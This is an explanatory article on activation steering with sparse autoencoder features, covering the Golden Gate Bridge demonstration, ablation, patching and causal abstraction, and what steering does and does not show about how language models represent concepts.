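# What successful activation steering with a sparse feature does and does not show about model representations

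## What does steering with a sparse feature involve?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. An experimenter adds a chosen vector to the numbers that the model has computed partway through, and the later layers continue from the altered numbers. In steering with a sparse feature, the vector comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train to break the model's internal state into a few recognisable pieces, called features. If one feature seems to stand for a landmark, and adding its vector makes the model write about that landmark, this alone does not show that the model's own processing relies on that feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)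 accept steering as evidence of causal influence, but warn that an intervention may also succeed by disturbing several features at once or through unintended pathways.

### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, typically thousands of numbers long. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it:

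stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares it to a wide radio band on which millions of channels run with almost no interference. Steering is mechanically simple because an experimenter can add a vector to the stream just as a layer adds its output, and nothing marks the vector as coming from outside the model.

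The vector at one layer and one position is an activation, written x below. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to a direction in activation space, and the concept is more strongly present the further x extends along that direction. Since models appear to represent more concepts than the stream has dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and they overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. Their evidence for the hypothesis includes successful steering along single directions, so using it to argue that a steering result reveals how a model represents something would be circular.

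### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned offsets. The function σ sets negative values to zero or, in some versions, all values below a learned threshold. Each entry of the list is a sparse feature, and its value zᵢ at a given token is its feature activation. Column i of W_dec is the feature's decoder direction dᵢ, so the decoder's output is a sum of these directions weighted by the feature activations.

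A sparse feature has an encoder, which detects the feature, and a decoder, which determines what the feature adds. Their directions need not match. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) takes the decoder direction as the learned representation, because weights that are good at detecting a signal may also reflect other things. Steering also uses the decoder direction.

Researchers train the SAE to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the feature activations that keeps most of them at zero. Neither term involves the model's output, so training keeps a feature if it helps reconstruct activations with a small penalty, whether or not any later layer responds to it. The word "feature" can obscure this, because Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A sparse feature is only an entry in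 the SAE's dictionary, and its causal relevance remains to be shown.

### How features get their labels

Training gives a feature an index number but no name. Researchers name it by running a large body of text through the model and looking at the passages where the feature is most active. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline in which language models write and score the labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) prints the prompt for one such labelling model. The model receives ten documents where the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ten where it is not, and has to infer what activates the feature.

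Researchers usually check a label by testing its specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly a thousand activations of a feature matched its proposed label, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched their labels well, but weak ones matched less well. It was harder to measure whether the feature becomes active whenever the concept is present, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept.

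Labels of this kind describe the inputs that activate a feature but not the feature's effects on the model. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that explanations of SAE features still rely mainly on such outside observation, and they train a model to describe decoder directions directly. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no effect, which is why they turn to steering.

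### Adding and clamping

The simpler way to steer is to add a multiple of the decoder direction d to the activation:

x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the steering strength. Alternatively, the experimenter can clamp the feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value c. To do this, the experimenter encodes x, computes the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, replaces the feature's entry in z with c, decodes the edited list and adds e back. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Without e, the edit would also remove whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and a change in the output might come from that loss.

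Everything except the edited entry cancels, which leaves

x′ = x + (c − z_f) d_f

where z_f is the feature's activation before the edit. Clamping is therefore also a matter of adding the decoder direction, with a strength that varies from token to token. Where the feature is silent the push has size c, and where it is already active the push is smaller.

A toy example with a two-number activation and three features shows the steps. Let the activation be x = (2, 1) and the decoder directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights are the same three vectors, with offsets −0.2, −0.2 and −2.5, and the decoder has no offset. Feature 3 is inactive at first because 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 2.5 is negative. The experimenter then clamps it to 5.

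| Quantity | Before | After clamping feature 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature activations z | (1.8, 0.8, 0) | (1.8, 0.8, 5) |
| Reconstruction x̂ | (1.8, 0.8) | (4.8, 4.8) |
| Error e | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Activation passed on, x̂ + e | (2, 1) | (5, 5) |

The activation has moved by (3, 4), which is 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8), and its length has grown from about 2.2 to about 7.1. At a token where feature 3 was already at 1, clamping it to 5 would move the activation by only 4 units, while adding with α = 5 would still move it by 5.

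Feeding the edited activation (5, 5) back through the encoder gives (4.8, 4.8, 4.5). Features 1 and 2 rise steeply even though we steered only with feature 3, because their directions overlap with feature 3's. This example exaggerates the effect by fitting three directions into two dimensions. The overlaps are far smaller in a real residual stream, but some overlap is unavoidable in a dictionary of millions of directions.

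### Difference of means, ablation and activation patching

Steering vectors can also come from methods other than SAEs. The most common alternative, difference of means, takes the average activations over texts that have a concept and subtracts the average over texts that lack it. The resulting vector is added to the residual stream in the same way as a decoder direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a refusal direction, built from prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it should answer. With this method, someone must choose the concept and collect the texts beforehand, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without anyone specifying the concepts.

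In ablation, unlike in most steering, the experimenter removes a feature's contribution where it is naturally active, usually by clamping it to zero, and measures what changes. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished text in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels". They ablated each active feature in turn and recorded the effect on the completion "sad" relative to "happy". The two features with the largest effects had labels about wanting to be alone and about sadness. Across this prompt and one other, a feature's activation correlated only weakly (0.12) with the effect of ablating it, so strongly active features on those prompts did not necessarily have a large effect on the completion.

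In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, the experimenter replaces all or part of an activation in one run with its value from another run. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome" and one about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If copying part of an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes "Rome" to "Paris", the copied part carries information that determines the answer. Whole-state patching copies the entire activation at a site. Either way, the model computed the inserted values from real input, which is not true of a vector that an experimenter has scaled by hand.

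### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

The best-known case of steering with a sparse feature comes from work by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2024. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, and about 65% of them never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. One feature that did become active had strongest activations that were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. It also responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions.

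The researchers clamped this feature at every token to ten times its highest value on the SAE's training data, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. According to *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic's summary published with the paper, the model normally answered a question about its physical form by saying that it had none because it was an AI model, but under clamping it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic also put the steered model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

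Other features also changed the model's output when clamped. Setting a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. The model predicted an error message for a correct program when a feature for errors in computer code was clamped to three times its maximum. Clamping that same feature to minus five times its maximum, a value the encoder can never produce, made the model predict a faulty program's output as if the fault were absent. Interesting results typically required values outside the range observed in the training data.

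The researchers said they wanted to establish that features have the causal effects expected of them, not to find the best way to steer, and that they had not rigorously compared features with other methods. They did informally compare them with difference-of-means vectors in seven cases, building each vector from only one or two examples on each side. The vectors steered as well as the features in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. This comparison favors the features, because they were already known to work in all seven cases, and the researchers noted that vectors built from more data might do as well or better.

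Anthropic's researchers called the steering results compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the features. Their argument has merit because the labels came only from texts where the features were active, while the steering took place where they were inactive, so nothing in the procedure guaranteed that the two would agree. Anthropic's summary concluded that the features are probably "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen similarly treated successful steering as confirmation of a feature's true label. But the inference is weakened because steering a feature where it is inactive gives no direct information about what it does when the model activates it unaided. In the abstract of their paper, the Anthropic researchers also acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture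 the model's computations.

The demonstration therefore establishes only the first of three claims about the bridge feature, which is that the direction can control the output. When the researchers clamped the feature, the replies changed in the way the label predicted. The second claim is that the feature contributes causally in ordinary runs, where its activation rises without intervention and later layers respond to the rise. Testing that would require something like ablating the feature on ordinary texts about the bridge, rather than clamping it to ten times its maximum during a question about pocket money. The third claim is that the model uses the feature to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and this might be false even if the feature matters in ordinary runs. Later layers might respond to it as a sign of San Francisco sights in general, in which case the model would use the feature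 but the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would be wrong.

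## What would it mean for a model to use a direction?

A model naturally uses a direction when three conditions hold in ordinary runs, where nobody edits the activations. First, the activation's component along the direction varies between inputs. Second, later computation depends on that component, so a different value would have changed the output. Third, this dependence fits the content that researchers attribute to the direction. If they label it "Golden Gate Bridge", an increase in the component should affect later layers as a mention of that bridge would, and differently from a mention of Alcatraz.

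A labelled sparse feature meets the first condition almost automatically, because researchers label it based on texts that activate it. The second condition is harder to meet, since SAE training doesn't take the model's output into account. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) points out that this biases SAEs towards missing features that have small activations but strongly influence the output. The paper's alternative SAE also uses gradients to select active features, and there is some evidence that its features steer better on average.

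Philosophers have proposed similar conditions for representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three criteria from Harding's earlier work. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state can get the property wrong. *Use and usability* (2026) defends the second criterion with an example from neuroscience. If a brain area holds information that an outside observer could easily decode, but no connection passes it on, the information plays no part in behaviour and may not count as a representation. The third criterion is more contested, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out. Natural use does not require it either.

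### Steering effect and natural contribution

Let h be the activation at the site of the intervention, and let f(h) be a number computed from the model's output, such as the score of the next word "bridge" minus the score of "tower". The rest of the run stays fixed. Steering with strength α along a direction d then has the effect

steering effect = f(h + αd) − f(h)

If the feature's own activation on this input is z, its natural contribution is the difference that this activation makes:

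natural contribution = f(h) − f(h − zd)

One can also replace the feature's activation z with its activation z′ on another input, and measure f(h + (z′ − z)d) − f(h). Steering, removal and swapping all move h along d, but in steering the experimenter chooses the distance, whereas in removal and swapping it comes from the model's own feature activations.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of removing a real sparse feature. They run the later layers twice, once on the SAE's full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without the feature, and take the difference in scores. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the SAE's own error out of the comparison.

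Removing a component and swapping in its value from another input can give different results. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works this out for an idealised model in which each component adds some amount of a fixed direction and the output is a weighted sum. Suppose a component with weight β adds a on input A and b on input B. Swapping the value from A into the run on B changes the output by β(a − b), whereas removing the component on B changes it by −βb. The size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. For example, a component that adds 4 on every input has a removal effect of −4β but no swap effect. It fails the first condition for natural use, so swapping matches the definition more closely. The difference matters less for a feature that is zero on most inputs, because removal then sets it to one of its ordinary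 values.

### Why almost any direction steers

For a small push, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(h + αd) ≈ f(h) + α ∇f(h)·d

The gradient ∇f(h) gives the rate at which f changes with each coordinate of the activation. The steering effect is therefore about α(∇f·d), which is zero only if d is exactly orthogonal to the gradient. A random direction practically never is. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with the gradient is typically about 0.012 in magnitude, so a push along it has roughly one eightieth of the effect of an equally long push along the gradient. The experimenter can make up for some of that by raising α.

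The formula does not include the values that the activation takes along d on ordinary inputs. The gradient describes how the later layers would respond to a change along d, but the earlier layers determine whether such a change ever occurs.

The approximation breaks down for larger pushes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the exact effect of an edit δ as ∇f·δ + ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes. For δ = αd, the second term grows with the square of α. If a direction has a first-order effect of 0.2α and a second-order effect of 0.05α², a push of 1 changes the output by 0.25, and a push of 10 changes it by 7, 5 of which comes from the second-order term. In Zhang and Wang's tests on attention heads and neurons, this curvature came mainly from the layers after the edited component. A strong push can therefore have effects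 that no small push along the same direction would reveal.

The first-order formula also limits what steering can reveal about which direction matters. If f is the whole list of output scores, the gradient becomes a matrix J, and the effect of a push is αJd. Adding any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to d leaves this effect unchanged, so infinitely many directions steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that behaviour alone cannot single out one steering vector. The argument is sound for a single prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one may affect another. They also added random vectors of length 1 to difference-of-means vectors, used strengths of at most 3, and found little change in the style of the output. These experiments are less persuasive, because pushes that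 small might do little even if J does not cancel them.

### A direction that steers without being used

A model with two coordinates is enough to show how steering differs from natural use. Let the output be y = h₁ + h₂, and suppose that h₁ varies across ordinary inputs while h₂ is always 0. The table compares the two directions on an input with h = (3, 0), where y is 3.

| | Along h₁ | Along h₂ |
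|---|---|---|
| Values on ordinary inputs | vary | always 0 |
| Gradient of y | 1 | 1 |
| Change in y after a push of 5 | +5 | +5 |
| Change in y after removal | −3 | 0 |
| Change in y after swapping in the value from (−1, 0) | −4 | 0 |

An experimenter cannot tell the two columns apart by steering alone. Steering along h₂ completely controls the output, even though the model never uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls such a direction dormant and reports similar cases in real language models.

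A labelled sparse feature must vary on ordinary inputs, unlike h₂ in the example above, but a small change makes the example fit. Let y = h₁ + max(0, h₂ − 20), and let h₂ range from 0 to 5 on ordinary inputs. Now h₂ varies and may track a concept perfectly, so it can be given a label, but its ordinary variation has no effect on y. Clamping h₂ to 50, ten times its natural maximum, raises y by 30. This feature therefore meets the first condition but not the second.

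### Sufficiency and necessity

Interventions can show that something is sufficient for a behaviour or that it is necessary, but neither implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference with two prompts, a clean one on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted one on which it does not. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

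Suppose a later component C switches on only if both A and B are on. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still off, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either one is enough to switch C on, restoring one of them restores the behaviour and corrupting one of them does nothing. Steering an inactive feature is like restoring a component, which tests sufficiency, and ablating a feature is like corrupting a component, which tests necessity.

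In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that a vector that reliably shifts a model towards refusal gives the experimenter a way to control refusal. Saying that the model has a refusal variable is a stronger claim, because it means that the vector corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the method had established.

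Ablation can also mislead when components are redundant. Suppose two components in Khemais's idealised model each add 5 on input A and 1 on input B, and the model answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 4. The sum is 10 on A, so the model answers "yes", and 2 on B, so it answers "no". Removing either component changes neither answer. But replacing one component's value on B with its value on A raises the sum to 6 and changes "no" to "yes". A researcher who only ablated single components would wrongly conclude that neither affects the answer.

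Language models also complicate ablation by partly compensating for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how other attention heads become more important when an experimenter disables one set, and Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour, though imperfect and noisy, in individual heads across several models.

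### Directions that are used but hard to steer with

A model can also use a direction even when steering along it barely changes the output. If later layers act only when two copies of a piece of information match, increasing one copy has no effect, even though the model relies on both copies in every ordinary run.

Saturation has a similar effect. An attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens with a function that flattens out at both ends. Suppose a feature raises one token's score 10 points above that of its only rival, which gives the token 99.995% of the attention. Removing the feature cuts that share to 50%, but strengthening it by another 10 points adds less than 0.005 percentage points. On an input where the rival leads by 30 points, the same push leaves the token's share close to zero. Steering therefore does almost nothing on either input, even though the feature can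 determine where the head attends on some inputs. *AtP* (2024) reports that gradient-based estimates missed many real effects in attention for the same reason, because the gradient is close to zero where the function is flat.

The rest of the model may also partly counteract steering. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair comes from counterweights that already operate before any ablation. They varied the strength of a signal in four language models and found that 68 of 81 later directions responded linearly. If they are right, a counterweight that softens the loss of a signal should also dampen an increase produced by steering.

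The effect of some features depends on the context. Hoang and colleagues studied sparse features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, including features that are active when the model copies a word or follows a rule given in the prompt. For one such task, ablating nine features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average, so the nine features clearly contribute as a group. But the effects of removing individual features of this kind were mostly scattered across the vocabulary, as one would expect if the right output changes with each prompt. Turning up such a feature would not consistently make any one word or topic more likely, so failed steering is weak evidence that a model does not use a feature.

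### Swapping values between runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a computation is true of a complicated system, such as a neural network. The description consists of a few variables and the rules that connect them, and a mapping translates states of the network into values of those variables. In Geiger and colleagues' formulation, the description holds if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the description. The description must match what the network does under interventions as well as what it does without them.

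Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task in which a network must classify whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A natural hypothesis is that the network computes one variable for "the first pair matches" and another for "the second pair matches", then compares them. To test the second variable, researchers copy the activity of the part of the network that supposedly carries it from a run where the second pair matches into a run where it does not. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should flip. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) turns this into a graded measure, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network did follow the hypothesised procedure, but they could find the variables only after rotating the activation space, because groups of individual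 neurons did not correspond to them.

This standard bases claims about representation on values that the model actually reaches, which excludes clamping the bridge feature to ten times its maximum. It can still lead to errors, because a swapped value that is ordinary in itself may be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation. Geiger and colleagues also acknowledge that the result depends on which mappings one permits.

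Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example of successful steering where the content is known exactly. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped that bit inside the model, using directions built from differences of means, and left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, against about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly. This is direct evidence that the third condition for natural use is met here, because an edit that merely favoured a certain answer would not have had this effect.

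### Why steering still counts as evidence

Steering is an experiment, so it gives better evidence of causation than correlation does. A feature may be active on every text about a bridge even though another part of the activation, which responds to the same texts, causes all of the model's bridge-related behavior. Joshi and colleagues describe the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has observed associations on the lowest rung and the effects of interventions on the next. Steering reaches the second rung because the experimenter sets the feature's value, and this causes whatever changes afterwards.

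A specific effect is also better evidence that a model uses a direction, because almost any direction will change the output somehow, but few would be expected to make a model talk fluently about one particular bridge. The strength of this evidence depends on what other directions of the same length do. Shih and colleagues tested this for function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They expressed each effect as a fraction of the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at all later layers. In a Llama model, the vector for translation into Spanish scored 0.82, while four other directions of equal length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the vector for the past tense scored 0.54, but three comparison directions, including one built for a different task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Specificity therefore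 supports the claim that the model uses the vector in the Llama case, but not in the Qwen case.

Even a specific effect may come from a neighbouring direction. Suppose the later layers respond to a direction u, and a sparse feature's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it. If activations along u and of the feature never naturally exceed 5, clamping the feature to 50 moves the activation 15 units along u, three times u's natural maximum. Clamping it to its own natural maximum would move the activation only 1.5 units along u. At 50, the output changes in line with what u represents, and if u and the feature have related labels, this looks like confirmation that the model uses the feature's direction.

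## How far outside normal activations does steering go?

An activation is off-distribution when it is unlike those the model produces on ordinary input. Strong steering can cause this by making the activation vector too long, and even modest steering can cause it by creating a combination of values that no text produces. The consequences depend on how later layers process the altered activation, which they first rescale.

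### What normalisation does to a strong push

In nearly all transformers, every attention layer and MLP normalises the residual stream before using it. Normalisation rescales the vector to a fixed length, so the layer receives its direction but not its length. Models also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, but this doesn't affect the argument. If steering lengthens the vector, the rescaling shrinks everything in it, including content unrelated to the steered feature.

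Suppose the unrelated content has length 100 and the feature's decoder direction is at right angles to it. If the feature's activation is a, the stream has length √(100² + a²). Rescaling the stream to length 1 reduces the length of the unrelated content to 100/√(100² + a²).

| Feature activation | Length of the stream | Unrelated content after rescaling | Feature after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
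| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 100.5 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 30 | 104.4 | 0.958 | 0.287 |
| 300 | 316.2 | 0.316 | 0.949 |
| 600 | 608.3 | 0.164 | 0.986 |

If the feature's natural maximum is 30, 300 is ten times that maximum, the multiple Anthropic's researchers used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. At an ordinary activation of 10, the rest of the stream is practically unaffected. At 300, everything else reaches later layers at about a third of its former strength, including any information about the user's question. Raising the activation to 600 hardly increases the feature's share but halves the remaining strength of everything else. Beyond a certain point, then, stronger steering works mainly by weakening the rest of the stream, which no natural rise in the feature would do.

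The effect also persists through later layers. Each later layer receives a vector of ordinary length, so its output is roughly ordinary in size. Adding that output to a stream three times as long as usual changes the stream's direction less than it normally would.

Lengths like this are far outside what models normally produce. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports the lengths of last-token activations on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In all but the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the lengths was between 1.7% and 8% of the mean. Even at 8%, a stream of length 316 in the example would be 27 standard deviations above the mean. Lengths varied more in some layers of Gemma-2-2B and GPT-OSS-20B.

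Shrinking the steered activation back to its usual length does not solve the problem. Its direction stays the same, so the next layer receives the same rescaled vector as before. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that two steering methods behave differently even though both keep the length fixed. How far each token's activation turns towards the steering direction also matters.

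### Steering vectors and natural changes

The numbers in the example are invented. Shih and colleagues compared real steering vectors with the changes a model makes by itself. They used the function vectors described earlier, which do not come from an SAE.

Their prompts contain ten worked examples of a task, followed by a new item to complete. In a correct prompt, each input has the right output, such as "perro" for "dog". A shuffled prompt pairs the same outputs with the wrong inputs, so it no longer demonstrates the task. To build a function vector, the researchers picked the attention heads whose average output on correct prompts most improved the answers when inserted into shuffled prompts. They averaged the outputs of these heads over 45 correct prompts, then used separate prompts to choose a layer and steering strength that worked well. The task was putting verbs into the past tense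 for Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish for Llama-3.1-8B.

The main test used 64 new prompts for each model. Every intervention started from the shuffled prompt and acted on its final token. The score was the gain in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a fixed wrong one. The reference was again the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. With this copying, both models gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on all 64 prompts. The table gives every other effect as a fraction of the reference gain. "Natural change" means the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts at the chosen layer.

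| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation copied in at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The prompt's own natural change, enlarged to the vector's full size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change on other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
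| Function vector for the other task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

If steering recreates the activation the model would have had on a correct prompt, then copying in that activation at the same layer should work, and the function vector should still work when scaled to the size of the natural change. Both predictions failed, with effects below 2% of the reference. The vectors that did work had lengths of 210.80 in Qwen and 20.22 in Llama, which are 77 and 26 times the median natural changes of 2.74 and 0.78.

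The tiny effect at natural size is about what we would expect if the effect were proportional to the size of the steering vector. Qwen's 0.544 divided by 77 is 0.007, which matches the measured value. Llama's 0.824 divided by 26 is 0.032, which is within the uncertainty around the measured 0.017. Two sizes are too few to trace a curve, but they show no sign of a threshold above which the vector works differently. The direction seems to have a weak effect that the experimenters amplified by scaling up the vector. At the size of change the model itself makes, the direction accounts for almost none of the behaviour at this layer.

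The equal-size comparisons found a specific effect in Llama but not in Qwen. They also show that Llama's function vector was not just an amplified version of the model's natural change, because enlarging that change 26 times pushed slightly the wrong way. Direction still mattered in Qwen, where a random direction had only about a third of the right vector's effect.

Two further tests narrowed down how the vectors work. In the first, the researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the early layers had converted the added vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. For all fourteen vectors tested, across four word tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, around blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. In the second test, the prompt assigned the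 correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers swapped the labels. Without steering, the models mostly followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not reverse with it. The vectors therefore do not carry an abstract signal for "the correct answer, whatever its label".

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and that it intervenes only at the last token of the prompt. The model might represent the task at other positions, spread it over several activations or build it up in later layers. The last possibility is worth taking seriously because the attention heads that supplied the vectors all lie in later layers than the ones where the researchers added the vectors. At the layer where the vector is added, an undisturbed model has not yet computed the outputs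 from which the vector was built, so it is unsurprising that its natural activation there contains little of them. The failed one-layer patch is therefore good evidence that steering did not reproduce the model's activation at that layer, but weak evidence that the model never uses the direction.

Steering can work without an edit of unnatural size. In the same paper's state-tracking task, an edit built from the difference between two averages of natural activations was enough to redirect the computation.

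### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) give a much more general argument that steering moves activations outside their natural range. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, they prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces, at any position. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 when the model's initial weights are random, and the result still holds after ordinary training.

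The proof considers the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt. As a function of the model's weights, this distance equals its own Taylor series around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability 0. A single setting of the weights with a positive distance rules out the first case, and the proof gives explicit examples of such settings. It covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors. It also covers a vector designed to match another prompt's activation exactly at one token, and shows that the match almost surely fails at the next token.

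A counting argument extends this conclusion to sparse features, which these cases do not include. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce only countably many activations. Steering moves an activation x along the line x + αd, where α can take uncountably many values. All but countably many of those values give an activation that no prompt produces.

Failing to match any prompt's activation exactly tells us little about an intervention, because the same argument holds for α = 0.001 and α = 300. It also holds for ablation, which subtracts a feature's contribution and so moves the activation along the same line, and for the average of two natural activations. If the lack of an exact match discredited an intervention, it would discredit nearly all of the experiments that could show that the model naturally uses a feature.

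The theorem does not show how far the steered activation is from natural ones, which is what matters. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. None of them produces the steered activation exactly, but some might come very close. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close to future work. They also note that the theorem assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round activations to finite precision.

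Their experiments do provide some evidence about distance. They used SipIt, which reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and repeats the search at the next position with the recovered tokens in place. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations in all three small models they tested, which had 0.5 to 1.2 billion parameters. When they applied it to activations steered with refusal or persona vectors, it found no match for any model or prompt, even at the first token.

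The failure to find an exact match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a natural activation at the first position depends on just one token, so there are only as many candidates as tokens in the vocabulary. Mishra and colleagues got a more informative result by taking the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually recovered the original prompt, with small deviations in the other cases, and the model answered the reconstructed prompt as if it had not been steered. Raising the steering strength did not bring the activations closer to those of other tokens. In these cases, steering moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without moving them near those of any alternative the search considered, so it did not resemble a change of wording. However, the search covered only prompts of the same length. It left out longer prompts that put an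 instruction first, which would change the activations by a different amount at each token.

### Steering along the curve of natural activations

A steering push doesn't have to be large to move activations outside their natural range. Natural activations for related concepts often lie along a curve, and a straight line between two points on the curve leaves it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day of the week, and fitted a smooth curve through the points. The days and the months each formed a closed loop in calendar order, while letters of the alphabet and people's ages formed open curves.

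If the seven days of the week sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes within 0.22 of the centre. Its midpoint is between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, slightly nearer to Wednesday and Thursday than to the others but not close to any of them. No question about weekdays would produce an activation at that point.

The researchers moved the model's activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line, which amounts to difference-of-means steering, or along the fitted curve. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. On the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any single day.

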